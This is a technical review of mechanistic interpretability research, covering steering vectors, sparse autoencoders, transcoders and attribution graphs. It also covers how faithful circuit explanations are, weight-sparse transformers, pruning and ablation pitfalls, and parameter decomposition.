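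But the vectors from examples with only four or six months mostly made the model give a neighbouring month, whatever k was. For the September to December set, this happened in 95% of cases. The average accuracy hid this error because a neighbouring month is sometimes the right answer. For example, a set of vectors that worked only for shifts of 0, 1 and 11 would be right for 3 of the 12 shifts, an average accuracy of 0.25.

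The researchers found the mistake by reading the outputs. They then left out those three shifts and subtracted the share of neighbouring months from the share of correct months. The difference was +0.35 for vectors from all 12 months and −0.94 for those from September to December. None of the 672 settings they tried for the intervention's layer and strength fixed the faulty vectors.

Less varied examples seem to have caused the problem, although the evidence comes from one model and one kind of task. They often made the first check easier to pass, so faulty vectors could score better on it than sound ones. A better test is to score the vector only on inputs where the intended operation and the most plausible alternative give different answers.

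## Do monosemantic features make circuit explanations faithful?

Monosemantic features make circuits easier to read, but they don't guarantee that a circuit matches how the network computes its output. A circuit built from the features of a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder describes that added network, which can produce the same output as the original network through a different computation.

The approach does avoid one problem with distributed alignment search. The added network learns its features from ordinary text before anyone chooses a behaviour to explain, so a researcher can't tune a feature until it has the expected effect.

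### Two ways to train the features

A sparse autoencoder turns a vector of activations x into a much longer list of feature activations z, most of which are zero, and then rebuilds x from that list:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the reconstruction. Training minimises

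sparse autoencoder loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on active features, and λ sets its size. A transcoder has the same form, but x is the input to an MLP layer and the target is the layer's output:

transcoder loss = ‖MLP(x) − x̂‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

A sparse autoencoder therefore describes what the activations contain, while a transcoder describes what the layer computes.

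The penalty itself introduces some error. Suppose the input contains one feature of strength s, and its decoder vector has length 1. The loss for an activation z is (s − z)² + λz, which is lowest when z = s − λ/2. If λ is 0.2, a feature of strength 1 gets an activation of 0.9, and any feature weaker than 0.1 gets an activation of 0.

After *Towards Monosemanticity* found readable features in 2023, researchers started building circuits from them. For example, Marks and colleagues applied their sparse feature circuits to subject-verb agreement, as *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) notes.

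Connections between sparse autoencoder features are hard to describe when an MLP layer lies between them. Suppose a neuron in that layer outputs ReLU(x − 1), and the earlier feature adds 0.5 to x. The output stays at 0 if x was 0, but rises by 0.5 if x was 1. The strength of the connection therefore depends on the rest of the input, and a real connection may pass through thousands of such neurons.

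### Circuits built from transcoder features

Transcoders avoid this difficulty because their features replace the MLP's neurons. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), write the direct contribution of one transcoder feature to a later one as

contribution = activation of the earlier feature × (its decoder vector · the later feature's encoder vector)

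Only the first factor depends on the input. The second is a virtual weight, so it can be used to study more than one input. For example, an experiment on one sentence might show that a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature. The virtual weights can also show whether English surnames would activate it.

Dunefsky and colleagues checked whether transcoder features were readable by mixing 50 of them from a 410-million-parameter Pythia model with 50 sparse autoencoder features. They judged each feature from the text that activated it most, without knowing which method produced it. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the sparse autoencoder features. The difference is too small to favour either method, and the results for random directions in BERT show that a pattern in the top examples is weak evidence anyway.

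The researchers also tested accuracy by replacing one MLP layer with its transcoder and measuring how much the model's loss rose. They did this in GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, the larger with 1.4 billion parameters. For a given number of active features, the transcoders did at least as well as sparse autoencoders. The comparison may slightly favour transcoders, because the researchers chose the learning rate for transcoders and then used it for the autoencoders too. The test also covered only one layer per model, so it doesn't show how errors would build up if transcoders replaced every MLP layer.

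In a better test of the circuits, Dunefsky and colleagues tried to work out what a feature in GPT-2 small responds to without reading any text that activates it. The circuit for one feature led back to a semicolon at the current position and to a surname, a year and an opening bracket before it. They guessed that the feature responds to semicolons in citations like "(Vaswani et al. 2017; Elhage et al. 2021)", then read the text that activates it and found that they were right. This is good evidence because they made the prediction first, although it concerns what activates a feature rather than how the model produces an answer.

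They also applied the method to the Greater-Than task, where one MLP layer near the end of GPT-2 small accounts for much of the model's performance. They ranked the layer's features and neurons by how much their activations varied across 100 prompts and kept only the top few. With fewer than 24, the features preserved more of the model's performance than the same number of neurons. Adding the 24th feature sharply reduced performance, apparently because it promoted all years about equally. Even the whole transcoder did not fully match the original layer, so the circuit was simpler but incomplete.

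### How to build an attribution graph

The attribution graphs in Ameisen and colleagues' work use a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one, with a separate decoder vector for each. The reconstruction of layer l's output is

ŷ_l = Σ W_dec(k→l) a_k

where a_k is the list of feature activations at layer k, and the sum runs over all layers up to l. Training minimises the total error across layers plus a sparsity penalty.

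The largest version for the 18-layer research model had 10 million features, about 88 of them active on a typical token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. A version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, 235 of them active on a typical token, and an error of 21.7%.

To explain a prompt, the researchers go through these steps:

1. They replace every MLP layer with the transcoder's reconstruction, which gives a replacement model.
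2. They adapt it to the prompt by fixing the attention patterns and the rescaling of the residual stream at their original values. They also add an error node wherever the reconstruction differs from the real MLP output.
3. They calculate the arrows between active features, input tokens, error nodes and outputs. The fixed values make these effects linear, so a feature's total input is the sum of its incoming arrows.
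4. They remove the nodes and arrows with the least influence on the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the amount of behaviour explained by 20%.
5. They label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

After the first step, the replacement model for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded easy cases by using only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. After the second step, the outputs match exactly because error nodes supply whatever the features miss. For example, if an MLP outputs 10 and the features reconstruct 8, the error node adds the other 2. The exact match therefore doesn't measure how much the features explain.

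The replacement and completeness scores are more useful. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to input tokens rather than error nodes. The completeness score gives partial credit by measuring how much of the input to the important nodes comes from nodes other than error nodes. On one example prompt, the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.61 for replacement and 0.80 for completeness, while ordinary transcoders, trained separately for each layer, scored 0.37 and 0.78. Even with the cross-layer transcoder, 39% of the influence came from error nodes, which nobody could interpret.

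### What a graph for one prompt leaves out

A graph for one prompt leaves out most interference weights because inactive features have no outgoing arrows. The 88 features active on one token have only about 7,700 possible connections. An interference weight between two active features remains in the graph, which is reasonable in a local explanation because the weight does affect the output for that prompt.

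The drawback is that the graph also leaves out features that matter because something kept them inactive. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, recognising a name suppresses "can't answer" features. A graph for a question about Michael Jordan would not show these features, although their inactivity helps explain why the model answers. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin. This works when a researcher already suspects what to compare, but there is no reliable way to find the important inactive features among millions of others.

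Fixing the attention patterns can leave the most interesting part of the computation out of the graph. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later says "Aunt" again, the model predicts "Sally" because an attention head attends to the word that followed the earlier "Aunt". The graph shows only that information travelled from the first "Sally" to the output. Similarly, when Claude 3.5 Haiku was given a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to the label "B" without showing how the model identified 1945 as correct.

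Kamath and colleagues responded to this problem with a method that explains attention patterns through interactions between features and adds them to the graph. Attention depends on pairs of features, one at each of two positions, so the method has many more interactions to consider. With 88 active features at each position, each head has 7,744 pairs to score. The method fills a gap in the graph, but it still relies on the features being the right ones.

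### Do the graphs predict the effects of interventions?

The replacement model may use different mechanisms from the original model, so Ameisen and colleagues treat a graph as a set of hypotheses and test them in the original. In one test, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to add 36 and 59. The graph shows one path that computes the last digit and others that estimate the size of the sum. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. This was still about the right size, but its last digit was the one produced by adding 9 and 9.

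This supports the claim that the paths are separate, but the finer details were less predictable. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, rather than the 92 expected from the same reasoning.

The researchers also measured how well the graphs' influence scores predicted how ablating one feature would affect another. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the scores ordered the effects perfectly. This is fairly good evidence that the graphs can identify which features matter.

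They are less accurate about the size of an effect, especially over many layers. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the local replacement model and the original model, the resulting changes one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The differences grew substantially in later layers. They suspect that holding the rescaling of the residual stream constant causes much of the error in size.

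The interventions in the case studies were also easier to pass than a test of single arrows in the graph, because the researchers usually changed several features at once and used the range of layers where the change had the largest effect. A successful intervention shows that the group of features can influence the output in the expected direction, but it is weaker evidence that the influence follows the route drawn in the graph.

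Researchers can also set conditions in advance that a claim about a mechanism must meet. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* describes how Hanna and Ameisen (2026) did this to study whether language models plan rhymes. To count as planned, a word had to be represented before the model wrote it, and that representation had to affect the word the model chose. Finding a feature with a suitable label does not establish either condition.

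### Missing, split and absorbed features

Reconstruction errors do the most damage on the part of the prompt that needs explaining. Ameisen and colleagues studied a prompt that asked for password-stealing software in scrambled spelling. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show how the model recognised the request. The transcoder had probably seen little scrambled text. Larger transcoders usually have smaller errors, but researchers still have the least reason to trust the features on unusual prompts.

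More features can also cause feature splitting, in which a feature that seems to stand for one concept covers only some of its uses. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during" and found that each feature for "during" was active on only some of them. Features also became more specific as the transcoder grew. A circuit found on one prompt may therefore seem not to apply to another, even if the model processes both the same way.

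In feature absorption, a specific feature takes over part of a general one. To represent New York, a transcoder could activate separate features for "US city" and "New York", or it could learn a single New York feature whose decoder vector includes both. The sparsity penalty favours the second option. The general feature then becomes "US city except New York", although each feature is still easy to interpret.

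This can mislead someone studying a circuit. If the "US city" feature activates a feature for prices in dollars, the circuit seems to leave out New York. But the original model might use the same step for every city, with the exception existing only in the transcoder.

Ameisen and colleagues deal with splitting by manually grouping related features, which makes the graphs much easier to read but takes a lot of work and loses detail. Smaller transcoders split concepts less but capture less of the computation. Other researchers have proposed "Matryoshka" sparse autoencoders, which learn general and specific features together. These could help with the choice between levels of detail, but they wouldn't remove the other sources of error.

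### A transcoder can invent its own mechanism

A transcoder can reproduce a layer's outputs very accurately while computing them differently. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, demonstrated this with a layer that takes the absolute value of each input. The layer treats every input separately, using two neurons for each:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

When the training examples were random, a transcoder learned these steps. Olah then made 5% of the examples identical, with the first three inputs equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. The transcoder learned an extra feature, with no counterpart in the original layer, that detected this example and produced its whole answer. This lowered the sparsity penalty, because one feature was active instead of three.

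In a simplified version, suppose the new feature computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and adds the result to the first three outputs, while the ordinary features for those inputs stay off. For the inputs (1, 1, 1), the transcoder correctly outputs (1, 1, 1). If the first input falls to 0.9, the real layer outputs (0.9, 1, 1), but the transcoder outputs (0.9, 0.9, 0.9), because the new feature makes each output depend on all three inputs when it should depend only on its own.

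Olah's proposed remedy uses this difference. The Jacobian of a layer is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Adding a penalty for differences between the two Jacobians,

‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

removed the memorised feature, although some of the ordinary features remained slightly distorted. Comparing the whole tables would be too expensive in a large model, so Olah compared their effects on random vectors instead.

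It isn't clear how well this would work in real models. A transcoder could learn features that change the Jacobian but barely affect the output. Matching the real Jacobian perfectly might not be desirable either, because superposition adds small effects to it that have no useful role. Olah presented the work as a very preliminary note and asked readers to have low confidence in its claims.

An ordinary transcoder also has to match the model's state after every layer, which limits how far it can depart from the original. Two sorting programs would likewise have to be similar if their memory matched after every step. Olah thinks this requirement greatly restricts the possible differences. The argument is weaker for cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write directly to many later layers.

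### Cross-layer transcoders can skip steps

Because a cross-layer transcoder can write to many layers, it can make a computation with several steps look like a single step. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, listed for the ICML 2026 conference, demonstrates this in a small network with a known circuit. The network receives four inputs, a, b, c and d, each 1 or −1, and checks whether a differs from b and c differs from d. Its first layer makes the two comparisons, and its second combines them.

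A cross-layer transcoder can skip the second step by recognising complete answers. For example, the feature

ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3)

is 1 when a and c are 1 and b and d are −1, and 0 on the other 15 possible inputs. Three more features like it cover the remaining cases where both pairs differ. The trained transcoder used a similar shortcut. It had eight features in use in the first layer and none in the second, but it reproduced the outputs perfectly. Ordinary transcoders, trained on the same network, recovered both steps.

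Researchers can distinguish the two accounts by blocking the first layer's output from reaching the second. The original network can then no longer produce the answer, so the transcoder's circuit wrongly implies that this connection doesn't matter.

The sparsity penalty helps to explain why the shortcut is attractive. In Ameisen and colleagues' version, an active feature costs

λ tanh(c × length of its decoder vectors × activation)

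where the length is that of all the feature's decoder vectors joined end to end. Four vectors of length 1 have a combined length of √4, or 2. If c and the activation are both 1, one feature that writes to four layers costs 0.96λ. Four separate features, one for each layer, cost 3.05λ.

In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones. Ordinary transcoders trained the same way had similar numbers in every layer. The difference is consistent with the cross-layer version moving computation into the early layers, but it doesn't prove that the resulting circuits are wrong.

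The graphs differed more clearly when Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model, predicted "sell" in the MIT software licence. The ordinary transcoders' graph showed general features for lists of present-tense verbs combining with features for words about selling. The cross-layer graph looked more like a memorised sequence, with most connections leading straight back to individual words. When researchers suppressed the general verb features, the model predicted "selling" instead. The same intervention had a similar effect on an invented licence, so these features do more than store the original text.

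That makes the ordinary transcoders' account more plausible, but nobody knows the correct circuit. The model might use memorisation most of the time and still respond to an intervention on the verb features. The IOI experiments showed that an intervention can also activate a route the model doesn't normally use.

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledged that a cross-layer transcoder may skip steps. On a prompt about Copenhagen, ordinary transcoders showed features for the city and for Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder combined the repeated steps, which hid this interaction but shortened the average path through its graph from 3.7 steps to 2.3. The shorter path is a helpful simplification if the layers merely repeat the same feature, but it is misleading if each layer does something new.

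Two possible remedies are to penalize a feature separately for each layer it writes to and to limit how many layers it can reach. In an informal trial on Qwen 3 models, the first change had little effect on how active features were distributed across layers. For now, comparing the graph with one from ordinary transcoders helps find steps that need testing.

### Features of the activations or features of the model?

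Olah's repeated example illustrates a broader problem, because the repetition was a fact about the data that the original layer did not use. In a 2025 essay written at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, Chughtai and Bushnaq argue that methods which examine activations in isolation are likely to find "features of the activations" instead of "features of the model". The first are patterns in the activations, and the second are the properties that the model's own computations use.

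Suppose a model predicts house prices from floor area and number of rooms. The two usually rise together, but the model might use each one separately without using their correlation. A sparse autoencoder could still learn features for "small house" and "large house", because they describe the data efficiently. These features would be real patterns in the activations but not steps in the model's computation.

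The sparsity penalty can also combine things that the model keeps separate. A model given red and blue squares and circles might process colour and shape independently. Describing a red square by its colour and shape takes two active features, but a single "red square" feature can describe it alone. The activations alone can't show which description later layers use.

In a reply to comments on the essay, Bushnaq accepted that training a sparse autoencoder doesn't always favour combined features. If three colours and three shapes are present at once, combining each colour with each shape takes nine active features, while representing them separately takes six. But the model might still represent them differently, because the sparser description isn't necessarily the easiest for later layers to use.

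In their final example, a layer approximates x² with ten neurons. Only one direction in the ten-dimensional activation space affects the output. The other nine are by-products of building the curve from ten pieces and are causally disconnected, like the first coordinate in the patching example. An analysis of the activations could give all ten directions similar importance. In a large layer that computes thousands of functions at once, such by-products might even look interpretable, because they would respond to inputs related to the same task.

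One commenter pointed out that the useful direction in this example is easy to find from gradients, since the output changes only along that direction. Chughtai and Bushnaq agree that information from other layers can help, and they list transcoders among the methods that use it. A transcoder has an advantage in the x² example because it imitates only the layer's output and doesn't need to represent the nine by-products. But its training doesn't account for how later layers use that output, so it could learn a "red square" feature even when those layers read colour and shape separately.

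Chughtai and Bushnaq's argument is a strong reason to check features against the model's later computations, but their examples show only how activation-based methods could fail, not how often they do. Another commenter reasonably argued that activations are a good place to start because they contain all the information the later layers need. Chughtai and Bushnaq also suggest decomposing the weights directly, so that researchers wouldn't have to choose the features first.

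### A test on a known mechanism

Researchers can also check these methods on behaviour that someone has already explained in another way. For the Greater-Than task, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) found neurons in GPT-2 small that work together to promote years after the starting year and suppress earlier ones. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder on the same model to see whether it would reveal a similar mechanism.

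The transcoder had 589,824 features, about 79 of them active at a time, and a token accuracy of 59%. Goodfire made an attribution graph for "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" and chose the features with the strongest effects on the ten most likely answers. It then measured which years those features promoted on about 100 prompts with other starting years.

Some features were clearly relevant. Several promoted larger numbers, and the text that activated them most often came just before a large number in a sequence. But the details differed from the earlier findings:

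- One of the strongest features promoted years above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it could promote 62 even after 90.
- Another had an effect on the answer only when the starting year was 11, which looks more like a memorised case than a general comparison.
- A third promoted small numbers and suppressed large ones, which is usually the opposite of what the task needs.
- A fourth promoted even numbers after odd ones, and was also active before the second half of pairs such as "pros and cons".

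These features could still combine to give the right answer. For example, a feature that always promotes years above 60 is harmless after 1711, and another feature might cancel its effect after 1790. Goodfire suggests that looking at features in isolation may explain some of the puzzling results. However, it measured what each feature promoted and did not suppress the features to see how the model's predictions changed. The test shows that the transcoder found relevant features, but not that the model uses them as the graph suggests.

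Choosing features from a single prompt may also have caused some of the differences. Dunefsky and colleagues used 100 prompts to choose transcoder features for the same task, and the top three features were closer to the known mechanism. Each responded to starting years in a certain range and promoted the years that followed. This fits Goodfire's suggestion that combining several prompts would remove some of the distracting features, but Dunefsky and colleagues also used an ordinary transcoder and studied only one layer. Separating these explanations would require running both kinds of transcoder on the same prompts and comparing their predictions with the effects of ablating the original neurons.

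## Can a model be trained or decomposed so that its circuits interfere less?

Yes, training a language model with very few connections gives much smaller circuits but takes far more computing power. Researchers can also split the weights of an ordinary model into simpler parts, which avoids retraining it but has worked best on toy models. Both approaches rely on ablation to decide which parts matter, so either can produce a neat circuit that the intact model doesn't use.

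### Training with one weight in a thousand

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to make features share less during training, rather than filter out interference weights afterwards. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each of the transformer's weight matrices to zero, and they gradually reduced the number kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

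A neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few dimensions of the residual stream, so spreading one feature over many dimensions would use up connections needed elsewhere. The model can also be much wider for the same number of nonzero weights, which lets more features have their own dimensions.

The models learned to predict Python code. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. To find the circuit for a task, they gave every node an on/off switch. A node is a single neuron, an attention channel (one dimension of a head's queries, keys or values), or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one dimension of the residual stream. They trained the switches to keep the task loss low with as few nodes on as possible, and mean-ablated the nodes that were off. Their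 usual target was a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer on a typical prompt.

The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model (one without the restriction) that predicted code equally well. When the researchers removed only a circuit's nodes from the intact model, it did much worse on the corresponding task, so the circuits contain parts the model needs.

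### Closing a quotation mark

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges, where an edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. An early MLP layer contains two neurons that respond to the opening quotation mark. One detects that there is a mark, and the other records which kind it is. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to decide where to attend and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. With simplified values, the steps are:

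| Earlier token | Mark detected | Kind of mark | Attention | Information copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double quotation mark | 1 | 1 | high | 1, so close with a double mark |
| Single quotation mark | 1 | −1 | high | −1, so close with a single mark |
| Any other token | 0 | 0 | low | almost nothing |

The two neurons and the head's two channels have only 41 connections to the rest of the model, including the 9 in the circuit. A person could check all of them, which makes it more realistic to trace this circuit from the weights alone, without choosing prompts first.

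Gao and colleagues also tested part of the explanation on ordinary code. They claim that the head's query is the same everywhere, so they replaced it with a constant. The loss rose by 0.000026 nats per token, compared with 0.000147 when they removed the head's output. The explanation therefore accounts for most of the head's benefit (about 82%), but not all of it. Only some of the circuit's nodes responded to a single feature across all the training text.

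### Counting brackets by taking an average

A more complicated circuit decides whether to close a Python list with one bracket or two. One attention head detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the tokens so far. A second head checks whether the average is above a threshold, and if it is, the model closes two brackets. For example, if each opening bracket counts as 1, every other token counts as 0, and the threshold is 0.15, the model closes two brackets when more than 15% of the tokens so far are opening brackets.

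| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Brackets closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.1 | one |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.2 | two |
| Long nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.1 | one (wrong) |
| Flat list after a stray bracket | 2 | 10 | 0.2 | two (wrong) |

The last two rows are predictions about when the model should fail, and both came true. A stray bracket in a code comment made the model close a flat list with two brackets, and it closed nested lists with only one when they were long. The whole model made these errors, so they can't be a by-product of pruning. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. Those models may be taking an average too, although other ways of counting brackets could also get worse with length.

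The published diagram leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons that pruning had kept in the circuit, along with their 1,217 connections. Gao and colleagues considered these parts redundant and scaled up two activations to compensate for removing them, but they warn that this kind of rescaling can hide superposition. To check one of the omitted layers, they replaced its contribution with a linear function of an earlier layer's. The loss on ordinary code rose by 0.0007 nats, compared with 0.004 when they removed the contribution entirely, so the layer was mostly redundant.

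### The cost of sparse weights

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Modern chips are fastest at multiplying large blocks of neighbouring numbers, but the nonzero weights in sparse models are scattered. Gao and colleagues expect better software to help but think sparse models will probably never be as efficient as dense ones, so nobody is likely to build a leading model this way.

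There is also a trade-off between a model's ability and how readable its circuits are. For a model of a given size, removing more weights made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both. But the researchers struggled to keep circuits simple in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights.

Even the sparse models had polysemantic nodes. In the harder tasks, a concept was often spread over several nodes that also had other functions, though less than in dense models. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition may be useful, or that their models were still too narrow. Some nodes, such as the bracket counter, also carry information in the strength of their activation, so a label such as "inside a list" doesn't fully explain them.

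### Linking a sparse model to a dense one

A sparse model would be more useful if it could explain an existing dense model. Gao and colleagues tried this by training a sparse model alongside a dense one and connecting them with "bridges". Before each attention or MLP layer, one part of the bridge translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and another translates in the other direction.

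Training penalises translation errors and also requires hybrids, which begin in one model and finish in the other, to make the same predictions as the dense model. A four-layer transformer has four attention layers and four MLP layers, which would allow 256 combinations of sparse and dense layers, but the researchers trained only on hybrids that switch once.

In one test, they gave both models a string that opened with a double quotation mark. They shifted the sparse model's channel for quote type toward its value for a single quote, then used the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A similar change to a channel that tracks whether a line should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

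These results are preliminary, and an intervention can succeed through a route that the dense model doesn't normally use. Gao and colleagues point out that each bridge is a kind of sparse autoencoder whose features are the sparse model's activations. Like a transcoder, the sparse model could therefore match the dense model's activations while computing them differently, though in both cases having to match at every layer limits how much the computations can differ.

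The restriction could also be put on a cross-layer transcoder instead of a new language model. Ordinary transcoder training penalises active features but not the connections between them, which is one reason the global weights are so noisy. Training a sparsely connected transcoder would penalise connections too. Farnik and colleagues (2025, cited by Gao and colleagues) similarly trained sparse autoencoders so that the Jacobian between their features is sparse. Each feature then depends directly on only a few others.

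A sparse connection penalty should make the graph more readable, but the graph could easily end up simpler than the model. Many weak connections in the one-layer transcoder study were helpful, and the penalty might remove them along with the interference. It could also favour cross-layer transcoders that skip steps, since a feature that recognises a complete answer may need fewer connections than a chain of features that computes it step by step. Anyone using the penalty would therefore also need to test the intermediate steps.

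### When pruning creates the circuit

An informal replication from 2026 found that pruning a weight-sparse model can produce small, readable circuits that don't match the intact model. The researcher trained new models on simple stories and used three tasks: choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, a simplified version of IOI, and choosing between a question mark and a full stop. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on the first two tasks. On the third, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and by a smaller margin.

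The most worrying result came from a nonsense task, in which the model had to follow a man's name with "is" and a woman's name with "when" in places where neither word made sense. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was over 95% accurate. The real pronoun task needed only about 10 nodes, so the larger size was some warning, but 30 is still very few. The model had no reason to learn the nonsense rule, so pruning had apparently selected parts that happened to produce it once everything else was removed.

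Other circuits performed real tasks but worked differently from the intact model. In the intact model, one head selected the name by attending to it from the end of the sentence, as one would expect for choosing a pronoun. The pruned circuit had no queries or keys for this head, so the head attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because the remaining value channels were active almost only on names.

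Some nodes changed meaning after pruning. One had negative activations on women's names in the pruned model, but positive activations on men's names in the original. Another distinguished questions from statements only after pruning. Labelling these nodes from their activations in the pruned model would misdescribe the original.

The simplified IOI task shows how this affects new prompts. In "when Mia was at the store, Leo urged", the next word should be "her", to match Mia. All the prompts used for pruning had one man and one woman, so a circuit could succeed in two ways:

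- It could match the gender of the first name.
- It could choose the opposite of the second name's gender.

If Rita replaces Leo, the first rule still gives "her", but the second gives "him". The researcher ran the pruning 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun a probability close to zero when both names had the same gender. The original model gave it an average probability of 0.81 on those prompts, so it can't have relied mainly on the second rule.

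The researcher blames the pruning method rather than the sparse training, which seems right. Nothing in these results suggests that sparse weights are harder to read. The results also don't show that the circuits found by Gao and colleagues are wrong, because the replication used different models and zero ablation. The researcher chose zero ablation because it usually gave smaller circuits, but later thought mean ablation might have been more faithful, even though it gave a circuit of around 100 nodes for the pronoun task.

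Gao and colleagues' method also has this basic weakness, because it searches for the smallest circuit that performs well. They acknowledge that mean ablation is not a complete test and that their circuits don't meet the standard of causal scrubbing. In early trials, resampling ablation reduced the circuits' performance much more than mean ablation did. Their successful predictions about brackets are better evidence for the circuits than their small size is.

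### Making the ablation harder to pass

Part of the problem may come from layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Suppose ten nodes each contribute 0.3 towards the right answer, and the whole stream has a size of 30. Their total contribution of 3 becomes 0.1 after rescaling. If pruning keeps only one of these nodes and the stream shrinks to 0.6, the remaining contribution of 0.3 becomes 0.5 after rescaling. The circuit then favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does.

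To prevent this, the researcher in the replication froze the scales at their values in the intact model. In the example, the circuit would then contribute only 0.01. With frozen scales, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. The circuits found with frozen scales did better on the same-gender IOI prompts in the larger model but worse in the smaller one. It isn't clear why the models differed, because the pruning settings may have suited one better than the other. Freezing the scales fixes this one problem but doesn't make the circuits faithful.

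More generally, the usual test can mislead because it removes everything outside the circuit at once. Suppose two parts outside the circuit, B and C, add 2 to the output and subtract 2 from it, respectively. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, so neither seems to matter, even though removing either one alone would change the output by 2. With thousands of parts, a search for circuits can find one that passes the test only because the effects of the parts it leaves out cancel.

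Stochastic ablation addresses this by removing random subsets of parts or reducing each part by a random amount. If B keeps 70% of its strength and C keeps 20%, their combined effect is 1.4 − 0.4 = 1, which reveals the problem. But random tests can miss rare combinations. If an error appears only when 20 parts are each on or off in one specific pattern, random switching will find that pattern about once in a million attempts.

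Adversarial ablation instead searches for the combination that does the most damage. In the example, it would keep B and remove C. This is a much stronger test, but it can reject a good circuit by exploiting tiny accidental effects. Researchers can limit this by making the search use the same combination for a whole batch of prompts, so that it can't adjust to the noise on each one.

### Splitting a network into its mechanisms

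Stochastic and adversarial ablation are also central to parameter decomposition, which splits up a network's weights instead of its activations. In Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, the authors write all the weights as a sum of components and set three aims:

- Faithfulness: the components add up to the original weights.
- Minimality: the network needs as few components as possible on any one input.
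- Simplicity: each component uses as little of the network's machinery as possible.

"Faithfulness" has a narrower meaning here than in the rest of circuit research. Components that add up to the original weights always produce the original outputs when all of them are present. But that doesn't show that the split is correct, because a set of weights can be written as a sum in countless ways. Choosing a useful one depends on the other two aims.

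The triangle of three features in two dimensions shows how this works. Its weight matrix W has the three feature vectors as its columns, and a natural split puts each column in its own component:

W = [v₁ v₂ v₃] = [v₁ 0 0] + [0 v₂ 0] + [0 0 v₃]

If only the first feature is active, the first component alone gives the same output as the intact network, because the ReLU removes the interference anyway. Using one component leaves out the interference weights that don't matter for that input. If the first two features are active, the first two components together give readings of 0.5 and 0.5, as the intact network does, so the split keeps the interference that affects the output.

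W has three components here even though it has only two rows. Standard methods such as singular value decomposition can find at most two components, so they can't find one for each feature.

Braun and colleagues find the components with attribution-based parameter decomposition. For each input, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output. It then runs the network with only the components that contribute most and trains them to reproduce the original output, while penalizing unnecessarily complicated components.

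Braun and colleagues tested their decomposition method on toy models with 5 features in 2 dimensions and 40 features in 10. The components pointed in almost exactly the same directions as the feature vectors but were only about 89% and 94% as long, respectively. They suspect that interference made the components shorter. When features interfere, the original model's output contains some noise, and each component may learn small parts of other mechanisms to reproduce that output. They also think interference made the smaller model particularly hard to decompose.

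A harder toy model had to compute 100 simple functions with 50 neurons. The method found a component for each function, even though the functions shared neurons. Removing half of the unrelated components usually made little difference. But some components also helped compute a second function, so removing them caused errors when that function was needed.

### Random ablation and a corrected result

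Attribution-based decomposition is expensive because each component is as large as the whole network. Researchers also have to guess how many components an input needs. To avoid both problems, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, split each weight matrix into much smaller pieces called subcomponents. Each one reads a single direction and writes to a single direction:

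W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ

Here v_c is the direction that subcomponent c reads and u_c is the direction it writes. A small added network predicts how important each subcomponent is on the current input, as a number g between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies the subcomponent by

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. If g is 1, m is always 1 and the subcomponent stays intact. If g is 0, m can take any value from 0 to 1. Training keeps the output close to the original while pushing g as low as possible, so a subcomponent should get a low g only if the network can do without it in many different combinations.

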